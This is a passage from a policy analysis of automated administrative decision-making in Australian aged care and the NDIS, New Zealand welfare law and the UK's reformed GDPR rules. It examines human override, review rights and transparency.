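The department allowed no exception for First Nations people either, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests. A delegate who found an error could ask for a correction within 42 days. That helps when an answer was entered wrongly, but not when every answer is right and the formula still produces a level the assessor considers unsafe.

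The older person, or a registered supporter, has 28 days to ask the department for an internal review of the decision. If section 81-10 binds the delegate, it presumably also binds the departmental reviewer, who could then correct the answers but not depart from the result they lead to. Applicants often don't know the reasoning behind their score, so they may not know which answer to dispute.

### The case for a binding formula

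The department's main argument is fairness between applicants. It told assessors that the tool gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs, and has pointed out that aged care money is limited. Assessors vary in experience and sympathy, and they work for many organisations. If some moved their clients up a level, those clients would gain at the expense of equally frail people whose assessors followed the tool. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for help at the level approved for them, so a more generous decision for one person could mean a longer wait for another.

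The scarcity argument has a flaw, however. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a digest of press coverage, the MP Rebekha Sharkie told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers. If he is right, a strict formula won't fix some of the causes of the queue.

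The department also maintains that clinical judgement remains in the system, because assessors use it when they choose tests and record answers. But this moves the judgement to a stage where it is harder to see. An assessor who thinks the formula underrates her client cannot record a different level and explain why, though she may be tempted to change her answers to get a higher one. Letting assessors override more results, with written reasons, would have given the department a list of cases in which clinicians rejected the result. The department would need something like that list to keep its promise to monitor and update the algorithm.

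Consistency is a good reason to start from a formula and require assessors to justify any departure from it, but a weaker reason to forbid departures, because a formula that omits something important will produce the same error for everyone the omission affects.

### Complaints, the Ombudsman and the Senate

The comparison with Robodebt soon reached parliament, where the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae on 9 February 2026 whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The tool had assigned a lower level of support than before to some people who had asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened. Lynda Henderson, who had helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

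A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November, iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Figures in Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* suggest that requests came in at nearly six times the earlier rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, only roughly one assessment in a hundred led to a request. But frail people who cannot see how the tool scored them are unlikely to appeal every mistake, so the number of requests shows that dissatisfaction rose but cannot be used as an error rate.

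In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation. The commissioners for human rights and age discrimination welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In the *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who scrutinises the whole aged care system, lists flaws in the tool among the problems that "all too often" speed up older people's decline. The list also includes long waits, co-payments and rising prices, so it does not isolate the harm the tool causes.

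In July the government made its first concession, announcing an escalation pathway through which assessors could refer results to the department if they thought them wrong. Anne Ruston of the opposition, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens and the independent David Pocock worked together to pass a private bill in the Senate that went further, requiring the IAT to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. In July 2026 the bill had yet to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

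Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in its fairness and consistency. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he also thought the department had failed to understand "key components of the legal framework it created", and might still not understand them. The emails of October 2025 are consistent with this criticism.

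EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anderson's findings. Assessors had no authority to replace the system's decisions, and the public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results. Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. He welcomed the material the department had published on 6 October but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. Whether they can is a sensible test for any published algorithm, because an accurate description can still omit what someone would need to check a single case.

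He also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1, on review and explanation, and 17.2, on a body to audit automated decisions. The government might reply that Commissioner Holmes had asked it only to consider these measures.

According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department had also not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the department's defence, because if clinical judgement enters the system only through the assessor's answers, the assessor's qualifications are one of the few safeguards. Anderson also thought the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint, from a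 family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

The department cited its 2023 trial and the later assessments, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He based his case on how the department designed, explained and supervised the system. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received wrong results, and the tool's accuracy remains unknown.

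The Ombudsman's central recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. Ten days before the report, the government had announced a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. The Ombudsman's proposal would let the person who has met the applicant correct the decision, whereas the government's route requires a case to be unusual enough to leave the normal process first.

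Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right" and promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report to be published in the first half of 2027. In late November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments, a power they still lacked a year after the tool became compulsory.

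### The disability law of August 2026

The NDIS had 774,456 participants in March 2026. Each has a plan that sets out the support the scheme will fund. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) approves the plans and pays the claims. The government introduced its amending bill on 14 May 2026. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026).

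The automation clauses are in Part 2 of Schedule 3. According to the Parliamentary Library's analysis of the bill as introduced, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), two new sections, 59B and 59C, let the head of the agency use computer programs to pay or reject claims, approve plans of the older type, and take other "administrative actions". The minister can add to the list by legislative instrument, a form of law that a minister can make without a new Act. In its explanatory memorandum, the government suggests possible additions, including deciding whether an applicant meets the age or residency requirements, which normally has a single right answer. It also suggests decisions in a new planning system that it is phasing in, where a person's budget depends on an assessment of their needs.

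The bill also introduced the term "evaluative determination" for three things a program may now do: exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement, or form a state of mind.

The third has a practical purpose, because many legal powers depend on what the decision-maker believes. For example, a person can join the NDIS only if the head of the agency is "satisfied" that the person meets the access criteria. A program doesn't hold beliefs, and after *Pintarich* a court might hold that its output was not a decision if no human had reached a conclusion. The definition appears to address this problem by letting the program's output count where the law requires a belief.

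The first two expressly go further than older Australian clauses. Section 6A of the social security law lets computers make decisions but doesn't mention discretion, so whether it covers discretionary decisions is a matter of interpretation. The NDIS bill expressly included discretionary decisions, whereas New Zealand's welfare law of the same year excludes them. The bill removed the main legal objection to automating every judgement in the scheme, though it did not itself do so. It left the minister much of the choice over which decisions to automate.

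The bill became law after the Senate passed it with 63 government amendments, which abilityNEWS, a disability news service, describes as mainly measures against fraud. They created offences for kickbacks, deception and the destruction of records, and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. One amendment let people who need continuous 24-hour support seek more money after a cut to a whole category of funding. The automation clauses evidently survived, although an amendment may have altered their wording. abilityNEWS mentions no change to them, and Pocock argued during the final debate that they remained unacceptable.

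### Safeguards and review in the NDIS

Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the bill in a June 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The government had spoken of "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. Santow and Sacher argued that the bill went far beyond such claims because it would also let a computer decide what support a person needs, which means weighing how a disability affects that person's life. They do not object to automating simple decisions, and they accept that humans are not always better than machines.

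They identified two weaknesses in the safeguards. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automated decisions but did not specify what it must contain, so a later minister or agency head could rewrite it. The bill also removed automated decisions from the normal system of internal review and instead let the head of the agency intervene at their discretion.

A participant whose plan is too small can make the agency reconsider it if she has a right to internal review, but if the agency has only a discretionary power to intervene, it may decline to look at her case. Santow and Sacher point to immigration, where a similar override has replaced internal review of some visa decisions and ministers use it only in highly exceptional cases. The comparison isn't exact, since the NDIA could choose to intervene freely, but nothing in the bill as they describe it would have required that.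 In aged care, the participant has a right to review but the reviewer may be unable to depart from the formula, whereas under the NDIS bill the head of the agency could change the outcome but had no duty to consider the participant's case.

Their article covers only the internal stage. A participant would still need a way to seek merits review, and Santow has warned more generally that automated NDIS decisions will be harder to review.

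The bill would also have made plans less personal by repealing section 31 of the existing Act, under which a plan should be individualised and directed by the participant. The government said it would move the relevant principles elsewhere, but the Parliamentary Library thought the rights-based ones, such as a participant's right to control her own life, would disappear. A decision that takes fewer personal circumstances into account is easier to automate, and Santow and Sacher saw the two changes as linked.

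Georgia van Toorn, a researcher the library quotes, wants the whole system open to scrutiny, including the algorithm, its classification rules and any training data. Parliament's human rights committee also raised substantial concerns about the bill. The concerns the library reports are about restricted access and reduced support, and they would apply equally if humans made every decision.

### The A$37.8 billion saving

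The 2026–27 budget projected that the NDIS reforms would reduce growth in the scheme's spending by A$37.8 billion over four years, though spending will still rise every year. Spending grew by 22 per cent in 2022–23 and 11.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, against a government target of 8 per cent.

Automation is at most a small part of this sum. Butler expects the scheme to have about 600,000 participants by the end of the decade, instead of well over 900,000, and wants to cut average plan spending from about A$31,000 to A$26,000. The law also lets the minister reduce whole categories of support. The library gives no separate estimate for automation, so outsiders cannot check how much it is expected to save.

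To shrink the scheme and meet its savings target, the agency will have to make a very large number of decisions that leave people with less support or none, and a program could help it do so quickly. If the program wrongly refused people, each mistake would lower spending and look like progress towards the target. These mistakes could continue until participants complained, whereas the finance department would soon notice overpayments. This is an argument for regular outside audits of any automated plan or access decision, even if officials act in good faith.

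Another provision increases the risk. Participants must keep records for three years, and the bill as introduced turned a paid claim into a debt if the person had not kept the required record of it. The Ombudsman called this potentially "a very blunt instrument". The library does not list debt decisions among those that a program may make, but it also mentions no limit on which provisions the minister could add.

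The government addresses automation most directly in its explanatory memorandum, which says the minister would authorise further uses only after work to make sure the provisions were suitable. That is a statement of intention, and a later minister could be less careful. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, Butler called the law "responsible reform" and promised stronger rules and better safeguards, but did not mention computers. His department has also stressed that change will be gradual. *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*, also from the department, says access arrangements will stay the same until at least 1 January 2028.

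The delay gives the government time to add the missing protections before the most serious decisions arise, but it does not postpone everything. Under the bill's original timetable, the power to automate claims and existing plans began a week after the Governor-General signed it.

### A government framework and a private member's bill

In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, with the stated aim of "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. This was one of five priorities for AI safety; others included workplace safety and the protection of personal data.

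Transparency was the most obvious gap. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, they included the tax office and Services Australia. Only four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, and they didn't explain clearly how. Nine others mentioned automated decision-making without confirming that they used it. No agency published a policy or guidelines. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, recommended that every authorised agency list the decisions it automates and give examples.

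A framework with legal force could require this of all agencies at once. It could also override weaker provisions in laws such as the NDIS amendment, if parliament wrote it that way. The government did not settle either point in its announcement. In October, three months later, the Ombudsman still considered the two Robodebt recommendations on automation unfulfilled.

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a more definite proposal, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, with Ryan as seconder. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney says the bill would set one standard for the whole government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions. High-risk decisions would need human oversight and an override, and people affected would have a right to a fast review. The bill would also carry out the Royal Commission's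 recommendation for a body to monitor automated decisions.

In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney argued that automation can process routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people can, and free public servants for cases that need judgement and empathy. She complained that the government repairs one system at a time and only after a scandal. She noted that its concession on aged care covered only "clearly incorrect" results and did not extend to the NDIS or welfare payments.

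Organisations that represent older and disabled people back the main ideas. Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing wants people to have access to "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision. Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations asks for a meaningful right to human review. Chaney also cites her survey of just over 760 people in her electorate, in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. Because it covered only one electorate, the survey is weak evidence of national opinion.

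The bill would fill most of the gaps that aged care exposed, although its effect would depend heavily on which decisions it classed as high-risk and how much money the monitoring body received. Its immediate obstacle is that it cannot pass the House of Representatives, where Chaney introduced it, without votes from the Labor government, which holds a majority there. The government backs the Attorney-General's framework, but there was no legislation for it as of the July announcement.

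## New Zealand's welfare automation law of 2026

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 gives the Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits and pensions, a general power to let computer systems make its decisions. The systems the ministry has described follow fixed rules. It has said the changes would not involve generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

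The minister, Louise Upston, promised that computers would make only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. That limit is government policy and was not written into the bill, so a later minister or chief executive could change it without going back to parliament.

### From child support to "any decision"

The Ministry of Social Development's power to automate decisions began with a 2023 Act that covered only the treatment of some child support payments, according to its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. The New Zealand Law Society's *Social Security Amendment Bill* (2025) describes a second bill that proposed to widen this power and introduce new non-financial sanctions for jobseekers. By 2026 the ministry was also using automation to renew Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit, and to carry out parts of the yearly reviews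 of other benefits. But section 363A(3) of the Social Security Act still limited automation to matters listed in four paragraphs.

As introduced in May 2026, New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* repealed that list and instead let the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under any provision of the legislation it administers. The bill also extended this power to social assistance programmes that the ministry runs outside legislation. Australia's disability law of the same year expressly allows a program to make an "evaluative determination". New Zealand's bill doesn't mention judgement, but "any power" includes powers that require it.

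The ministry's immediate plans were much narrower than the clause. It set them out in a disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026):

- **Yearly reviews.** The system continues a benefit if the client confirms that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the client does not reply in time.
- **Medical reviews.** The system processes work capacity certificates for two health-related benefits when the client declares no change, and again suspends the benefit if there is no reply.
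- **Children who turn 18.** The system removes the child from a parent's or caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still in education and financially dependent.

The first of these powers took effect on 1 July 2026, when the Ministry of Social Development approved a system to review two benefits for people who care for other people's children, according to its *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026).

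### An income update and a sanction

Suppose a woman's benefit is due for its review, which the ministry must carry out at least once every 52 weeks. The ministry writes to her at least 20 working days beforehand and shows her the information it holds. Under the ministry's plan, if she confirms online that the information is correct, the system continues her benefit at the same rate. If she reports a change in income, such as higher earnings, a member of staff works out what she should get.

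Staff are also meant to consider asking for more information when a lack of change looks suspicious, for example when a client's declared income has stayed the same for three calendar years. The bill's explanatory note gives this task to "MSD staff", but the clause gives it only to "MSD", the ministry. Read literally, the general power would let an automated system meet this obligation too.

Updating a client's income to include child support has not needed staff since 2023. Under the Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023), a system takes child support data from Inland Revenue, the tax department. The system matches each payment to a client and counts it as income over four or five weeks. The ministry can do this without the ten working days' notice it would otherwise give before an adverse action.

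Suppose a man on Jobseeker Support misses a compulsory appointment because his daughter is ill. Before the ministry reduces his benefit as a sanction, somebody has to decide whether he broke an obligation and whether his excuse is good enough. The second decision takes judgement. The ministry told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, that it did not automate decisions about failed obligations or sanctions "and does not plan to". If that remains true, staff would decide his case.

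The text of the bill doesn't require this. The Ministry of Social Development administers the Social Security Act, so the general power covers sanctions under the Act as well as routine renewals. The ministry's current rules on automation, in *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard*, list sanctions among the matters they cover. The ministry may have included sanctions only as a precaution, but it wouldn't need safeguards for automated sanctions if the law prohibited them.

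The woman with the routine review could be worse off than the man who missed his appointment. If she does not reply by the deadline, the system suspends her benefit, and for some benefits the bill requires the ministry to suspend most of her other payments too. If she still has not replied after eight more weeks, or two years for some pensioners, the ministry must cancel them, backdated to the day of suspension. The ministry may extend the deadline by up to 20 working days if she has a good reason and contacts it before the deadline passes.

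The government reasonably argues that it can't keep paying people indefinitely without checking their circumstances, and it does not treat this suspension as a penalty. But the recipient loses her income just as she would under a sanction, and no official has to consider her case first.

### How much "straightforward" excludes

*Modernising our processes*, a web page for clients of Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, comes closest to defining a straightforward decision. It describes a rules-based decision as one that requires no discretion and is made on "clear, set criteria" from information the ministry holds. This description would exclude most hard cases if it were in the statute. German and Finnish law do limit fully automated administrative decisions to cases without discretion.

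The ministry's reason for wanting the new power also fits poorly with the minister's promise. Its disclosure statement says the Act "contains discretionary powers" that prevented further automation of some processes without a change in the law. If computers were to make only decisions that involve no discretion, those powers should not have mattered. There may be an innocent explanation, because statutes often say that an agency "may" do something it does routinely in every similar case. But a clause wide enough to cover those cases also covers decisions that need real judgement.

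The ministry's 2023 standard expressly allowed staff to automate a discretionary decision once they had identified the legal risks and the manager responsible for the process had seen those risks reduced or had accepted them. The ministry has since replaced that version, but the chief executive can still approve exceptions to the standard.

Parliament can also automate a discretionary decision by removing the discretion. Before the reform, the ministry could choose to keep paying for an 18-year-old who was still at school and not financially independent. Under the bill, the benefit stops covering the child unless the caregiver replies with the right information. A computer can apply that rule without judgement, so it passes the "straightforward" test, which the old decision would have failed.

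There is some doubt about the law's final form because the ministry's notice of 1 July 2026 cites section 363A(3) as its authority, and the bill as introduced repealed that subsection from the same date. Either the ministry cited the wrong provision or some version of the subsection survived. If the original list survived, the power would be narrower than the bill's explanatory note describes.

### A standard that the ministry writes for itself

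The main safeguard is the Automated Decision-Making Standard, which the law has required the ministry to keep in force since July 2023. The 2026 bill listed seven topics that the standard must address:

- accuracy and reliability
- bias and discrimination
- legal and policy considerations
- fraud
- transparency
- human oversight
- compliance and assurance

The bill doesn't say what the standard must require on any of them. A weak rule on human oversight would still "address" human oversight.

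The 2023 version shows how the ministry approached these topics when it could choose its own rules. Staff had to test a system for accuracy and bias before using it. If they found unintended bias, they had to remove or reduce it, and the business owner had to accept any remaining risk. If they could not reduce the bias enough, a human had to take a substantial part in the decision. The ministry had to publish which decisions it automated and tell each person affected that a computer had made the decision, what the decision was and how to challenge it. The ministry could not automate the review of a challenged decision.

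These rules are sensible, and the last is particularly useful to someone whose benefit has stopped. Work and Income still promises that a person will review each challenged case individually, but automation bias may affect the reviewer. Simon McCallum, an AI expert at Victoria University of Wellington, warned in an RNZ report (2025) that a human "won't think fresh" about a decision that has already been made automatically. He was discussing the ministry's plan to renew Jobseeker Support automatically and leave refusals to staff. Under that plan, the official who takes a case may already know that the system did not approve it.

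Claimants can still appeal decisions in the yearly reviews to outside bodies: a benefits review committee, then an appeal authority and the courts, with a medical board for medical questions. In this respect New Zealand's bill is better than Australia's disability bill, which removed automated decisions from normal internal review.

Checks on the system as a whole are much weaker. The ministry approves the standard. It must consult the Privacy Commissioner and, since the reform, the Human Rights Commission, but neither can veto it. Under the 2023 version, the ministry checked each new system through its own certification process. Somebody had to review compliance at least once every three years, but the standard did not require a reviewer from outside the ministry. Work and Income makes one of the ministry's general managers responsible for any problems.

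The bill does not require an outside body to audit the results. The Ombudsman can investigate complaints, but an auditor could check a sample of automatic suspensions to see how many people were still entitled to the money, including those who missed a letter and never complained.

### Savings of NZ$158 million, mostly from another law

In a statement on the day the bill passed, Upston said that the ministry makes "millions of decisions" a year, many of them straightforward, and that unnecessary manual work and duplication cause delays for clients (New Zealand Government, 2026). She argued that automation would free case managers to help people into jobs, reduce errors and prevent unnecessary debts. She did not say how many decisions computers would take over or how many staff hours they would save.

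According to the disclosure statement, the automation package in Budget 2025 and an earlier law on mandatory reviews are together expected to save NZ$158 million over five years after operating costs. Only about NZ$20.5 million of that, or 13 per cent, comes from the 2026 bill, all of it from the new rule for children who turn 18.

The ministry does not explain how it calculated the NZ$20.5 million, but the obvious source is lower benefit payments. Some caregivers will lose money because their child has left school, and the ministry should not be paying for those children. Others will have a child still at school but will have missed the letter, and if they never reply, the government saves just as much. Work and Income plans to contact caregivers 25 working days before the child's birthday, which should reduce the number who lose money this way, but the forecast does not separate the two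 groups.

The ministry also expects automated reviews to reduce the burden on frontline staff and improve accuracy, but it counts no savings from these benefits. This may be prudent accounting, but it means nobody can later compare the promised gain in staff time with the actual gain.

### One day in parliament

The bill had its first and third readings on 29 May 2026 and became law on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). Crimp explains in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the government used urgency, a procedure that let it skip the select committee stage. As a result, parliament produced no committee report and held no public consultation on the bill. The campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech says in its critique, *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*,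 that the government had also redacted parts of the regulatory impact statement.

The ministry produced that statement in February 2025 and an addendum in April 2026. Its quality panel found that the addendum only partially met the requirements, because consultation had been limited. The ministry had not consulted Māori on the specific proposals, although they are overrepresented in the welfare system. It expected its standard and ethics checks to protect them from biased decisions.

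In October 2025, before the bill reached parliament, an official committee that advises on legislative design pointed to the risks of a broad power to automate. The ministry responded by strengthening oversight but kept the flexibility. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025), in a submission on the earlier bill, had recommended reviewing the ministry's standard before any expansion. It supported the new safeguards in the 2026 bill but remained concerned about the general power. A select committee could have asked why the minister's promise about discretion was not in the bill.

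The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) objected that the bill allowed automation of "any and all decisions on benefits", which is a fair description of the clause. Its spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, argued that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs that week, and compared the bill to Robodebt. The comparison is only partly right, because New Zealand's reviews rely on what clients confirm, and the ministry's plan does not derive fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, as Robodebt did. But in both systems a person who does not answer a letter can lose money without an official examining the case.

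By August the ministry was having trouble with another law that parliament had passed under urgency, this one in the previous year. According to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), a backlog of paperwork had led to wrongly suspended benefits, and thousands of pensioners had missed a winter energy payment. The association, a union, blamed the loss of hundreds of jobs at the ministry and said the ministry no longer had the staff to monitor automated decisions properly.

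The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, and by its own account people had processed the failed changes. Upston could reasonably reply that a computer would have cleared the simple cases and prevented some of the backlog. But clients can answer a review online, by phone or by post, and a system that suspends benefits automatically could treat an unopened letter as a failure to reply.

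## The United Kingdom's reversal of the default on automated decisions

Britain changed the rules on automated decisions for almost every organisation that uses personal data to make decisions about people, from banks and employers to local councils, whereas New Zealand's 2026 law covers the decisions of a single ministry. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, and the section took full effect on 5 February 2026, "with minimal notice", according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

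Under the old article, an organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to a computer only if one of three exceptions applied. Now it usually can, as long as the person affected can challenge the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

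The new articles apply to simple scoring formulas as well as to machine-learning models. Unlike the Australian deeming provisions, they don't treat a computer's output as an official's decision. A British agency still needs its own legal power to decide, such as the one in the 1998 clause on benefits. Section 80 removes a separate restriction that data protection law had placed on both companies and public bodies.

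### The four new articles

Article 22A defines which decisions the rules cover. As before, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict things such as a person's reliability or finances.

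The Act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, the regulator (the ICO) suggests that the person involved should review the decision, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. The review has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is designing the system or typing in the data.

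In the same chapter, the ICO says that a computer does not make a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as when a shop's payment system rejects a type of card. But benefit and tax systems also apply rules that humans have set. The ICO probably doesn't mean to exclude them, because it lists benefit refusals and tax liabilities among decisions with a legal effect. Its worked example of a benefit decision involves profiling, however, and a department with a purely rule-based system like Robodebt could try to argue that its program made no decision. The ICO could settle the point with one sentence in the final guidance.

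Article 22B keeps something close to the old prohibition for special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A solely automated significant decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This matters a good deal for disability benefits, which depend on health information. The article also bars organisations from basing automated decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose approved in advance, such as preventing fraud, for which they don't normally have to weigh the effect on the people concerned.

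Article 22C sets out the safeguards. An organisation that makes a solely automated significant decision must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention from the organisation;
- let the person contest it.

This list protects individuals better than the old article's minimum because it includes information about the particular decision and applies to decisions that a statute authorises, which include much of what governments do.

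Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to make regulations that add to the safeguards, specify how organisations must provide them or rule that a particular measure is inadequate. These regulations may not amend Article 22C, so they can only make the safeguards stricter.

But the minister may also declare that certain types of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A regulation could provide that a clerk's brief look at a computer's recommendation counts as meaningful involvement. Every decision made that way would fall outside Article 22C, without any change to the article's wording. A similar power lets the minister specify which effects count as "similarly significant". While parliament was considering the bill, critics objected that ministers would be able to redefine its central concepts. The minister can also use both powers to extend protection,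 and parliament has to approve any regulations before they take effect.

### One loan refusal under two rules

Suppose a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan to replace her car. The lender's program uses her income, her recent bank transactions and a report from a credit reference agency, and refuses her within seconds. No employee sees the application. The report wrongly attributes a previous tenant's missed payment to her.

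Under the old article, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, the lender needed an exception to refuse her without an employee first taking a real part in the decision. It would probably have argued that an automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract with her, or asked for her explicit consent.

Under the new articles, if the lender uses no special category data, it needs no exception, only a lawful basis, which the UK GDPR requires for any use of personal data. The most flexible basis is "legitimate interests", and the ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) explains how to test whether it applies. The lender carries out this test itself and does not need anyone's permission. It must identify a legitimate purpose, show that the automated processing is necessary to achieve it, and balance that purpose against the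 applicant's interests.

Before the program refuses anybody, the lender therefore has to:

1. record its lawful basis, and carry out a fuller data protection impact assessment if the system is likely to create a high risk for people;
2. tell applicants, when it collects their details, that a computer will make the decision, how it broadly works and what the consequences may be;
3. set up a way for applicants to challenge a decision, with reviewers who have the authority to change it.

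The lender must then tell the woman about the decision and how she can challenge it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system found.

The applicant then has to read the explanation, realise that the missed payment is not hers, find evidence and ask for a review. The lender must act within one month, but it can take two more if her request is complex. If it uses all that time, she could be without a car for three months or have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

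The new law is not much worse for this applicant, and it may be better. The lender could probably have automated the refusal under the old law's contract exception, and she now has a clearer right to an explanation. Without that explanation, she might never have discovered the missed payment.

The reform makes more difference to decisions that didn't fit the old exceptions. One of the ICO's examples is an employer that wants a computer to sift job applications. The employer can't easily rely on contract, since it will never employ most of the applicants, or on consent, since people who want a job are in a poor position to refuse. The employer can now rely on legitimate interests instead. Public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks, but they can automate decisions where this is necessary to carry out a task or exercise a power laid down by law.

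### Who pays for a mistake

An organisation that reviews decisions on request pays for a review only when somebody complains, rather than before every decision. The people who don't complain bear the consequences of any mistake.

Suppose a lender is about to refuse loans to 200 people, 20 of them wrongly, and a review costs £10 and always finds the mistake. If the lender reviews every refusal beforehand, it spends £2,000 and wrongly refuses nobody. If it reviews only the refusals that people complain about, and 30 people complain, including six of the 20, it spends £300. The lender saves £1,700, but its accounts don't record the losses of the 14 people who should have had a loan.

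The people who complain are unlikely to be a random sample of those affected by automated decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that people in financial difficulty and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge an automated decision. A wrong refusal may also hurt these people the most.

The example overstates how well human reviewers perform, since they miss some errors and may simply agree with the computer. Reviewing everybody also delays the 180 people whom the lender was right to refuse, and they gain nothing from it. A lender has a commercial reason to find mistakes, because it loses a good customer each time, whereas a wrong refusal saves a benefits agency money, as in Australia's disability scheme. Leaving human review until after a complaint is therefore riskier in government than in lending.

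An organisation can reduce the harm by learning from the complaints it receives. In the example, one challenge in five succeeds, so the lender ought to look for the same fault in its other refusals. The ICO recommends monitoring the results of reviews for this reason, but it says organisations "should" do this, not that they "must".

### Police and intelligence services

Section 80 also contains separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. These rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect, so a mistaken decision in someone's favour needs no safeguards. These bodies may use sensitive data in a solely automated decision if a law requires or authorises the decision, and they do not also have to show a substantial public interest.

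The police must normally offer the same four safeguards as a lender. But a force can withhold all of them if necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect national security. A suspect may then never learn that a computer made the decision, and so be unable to challenge it. The force must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody complains, which the law doesn't require of a lender. But the reviewer works for the same force, and hardly anyone outside it will know that the review took place.

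The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file.

### The case for growth

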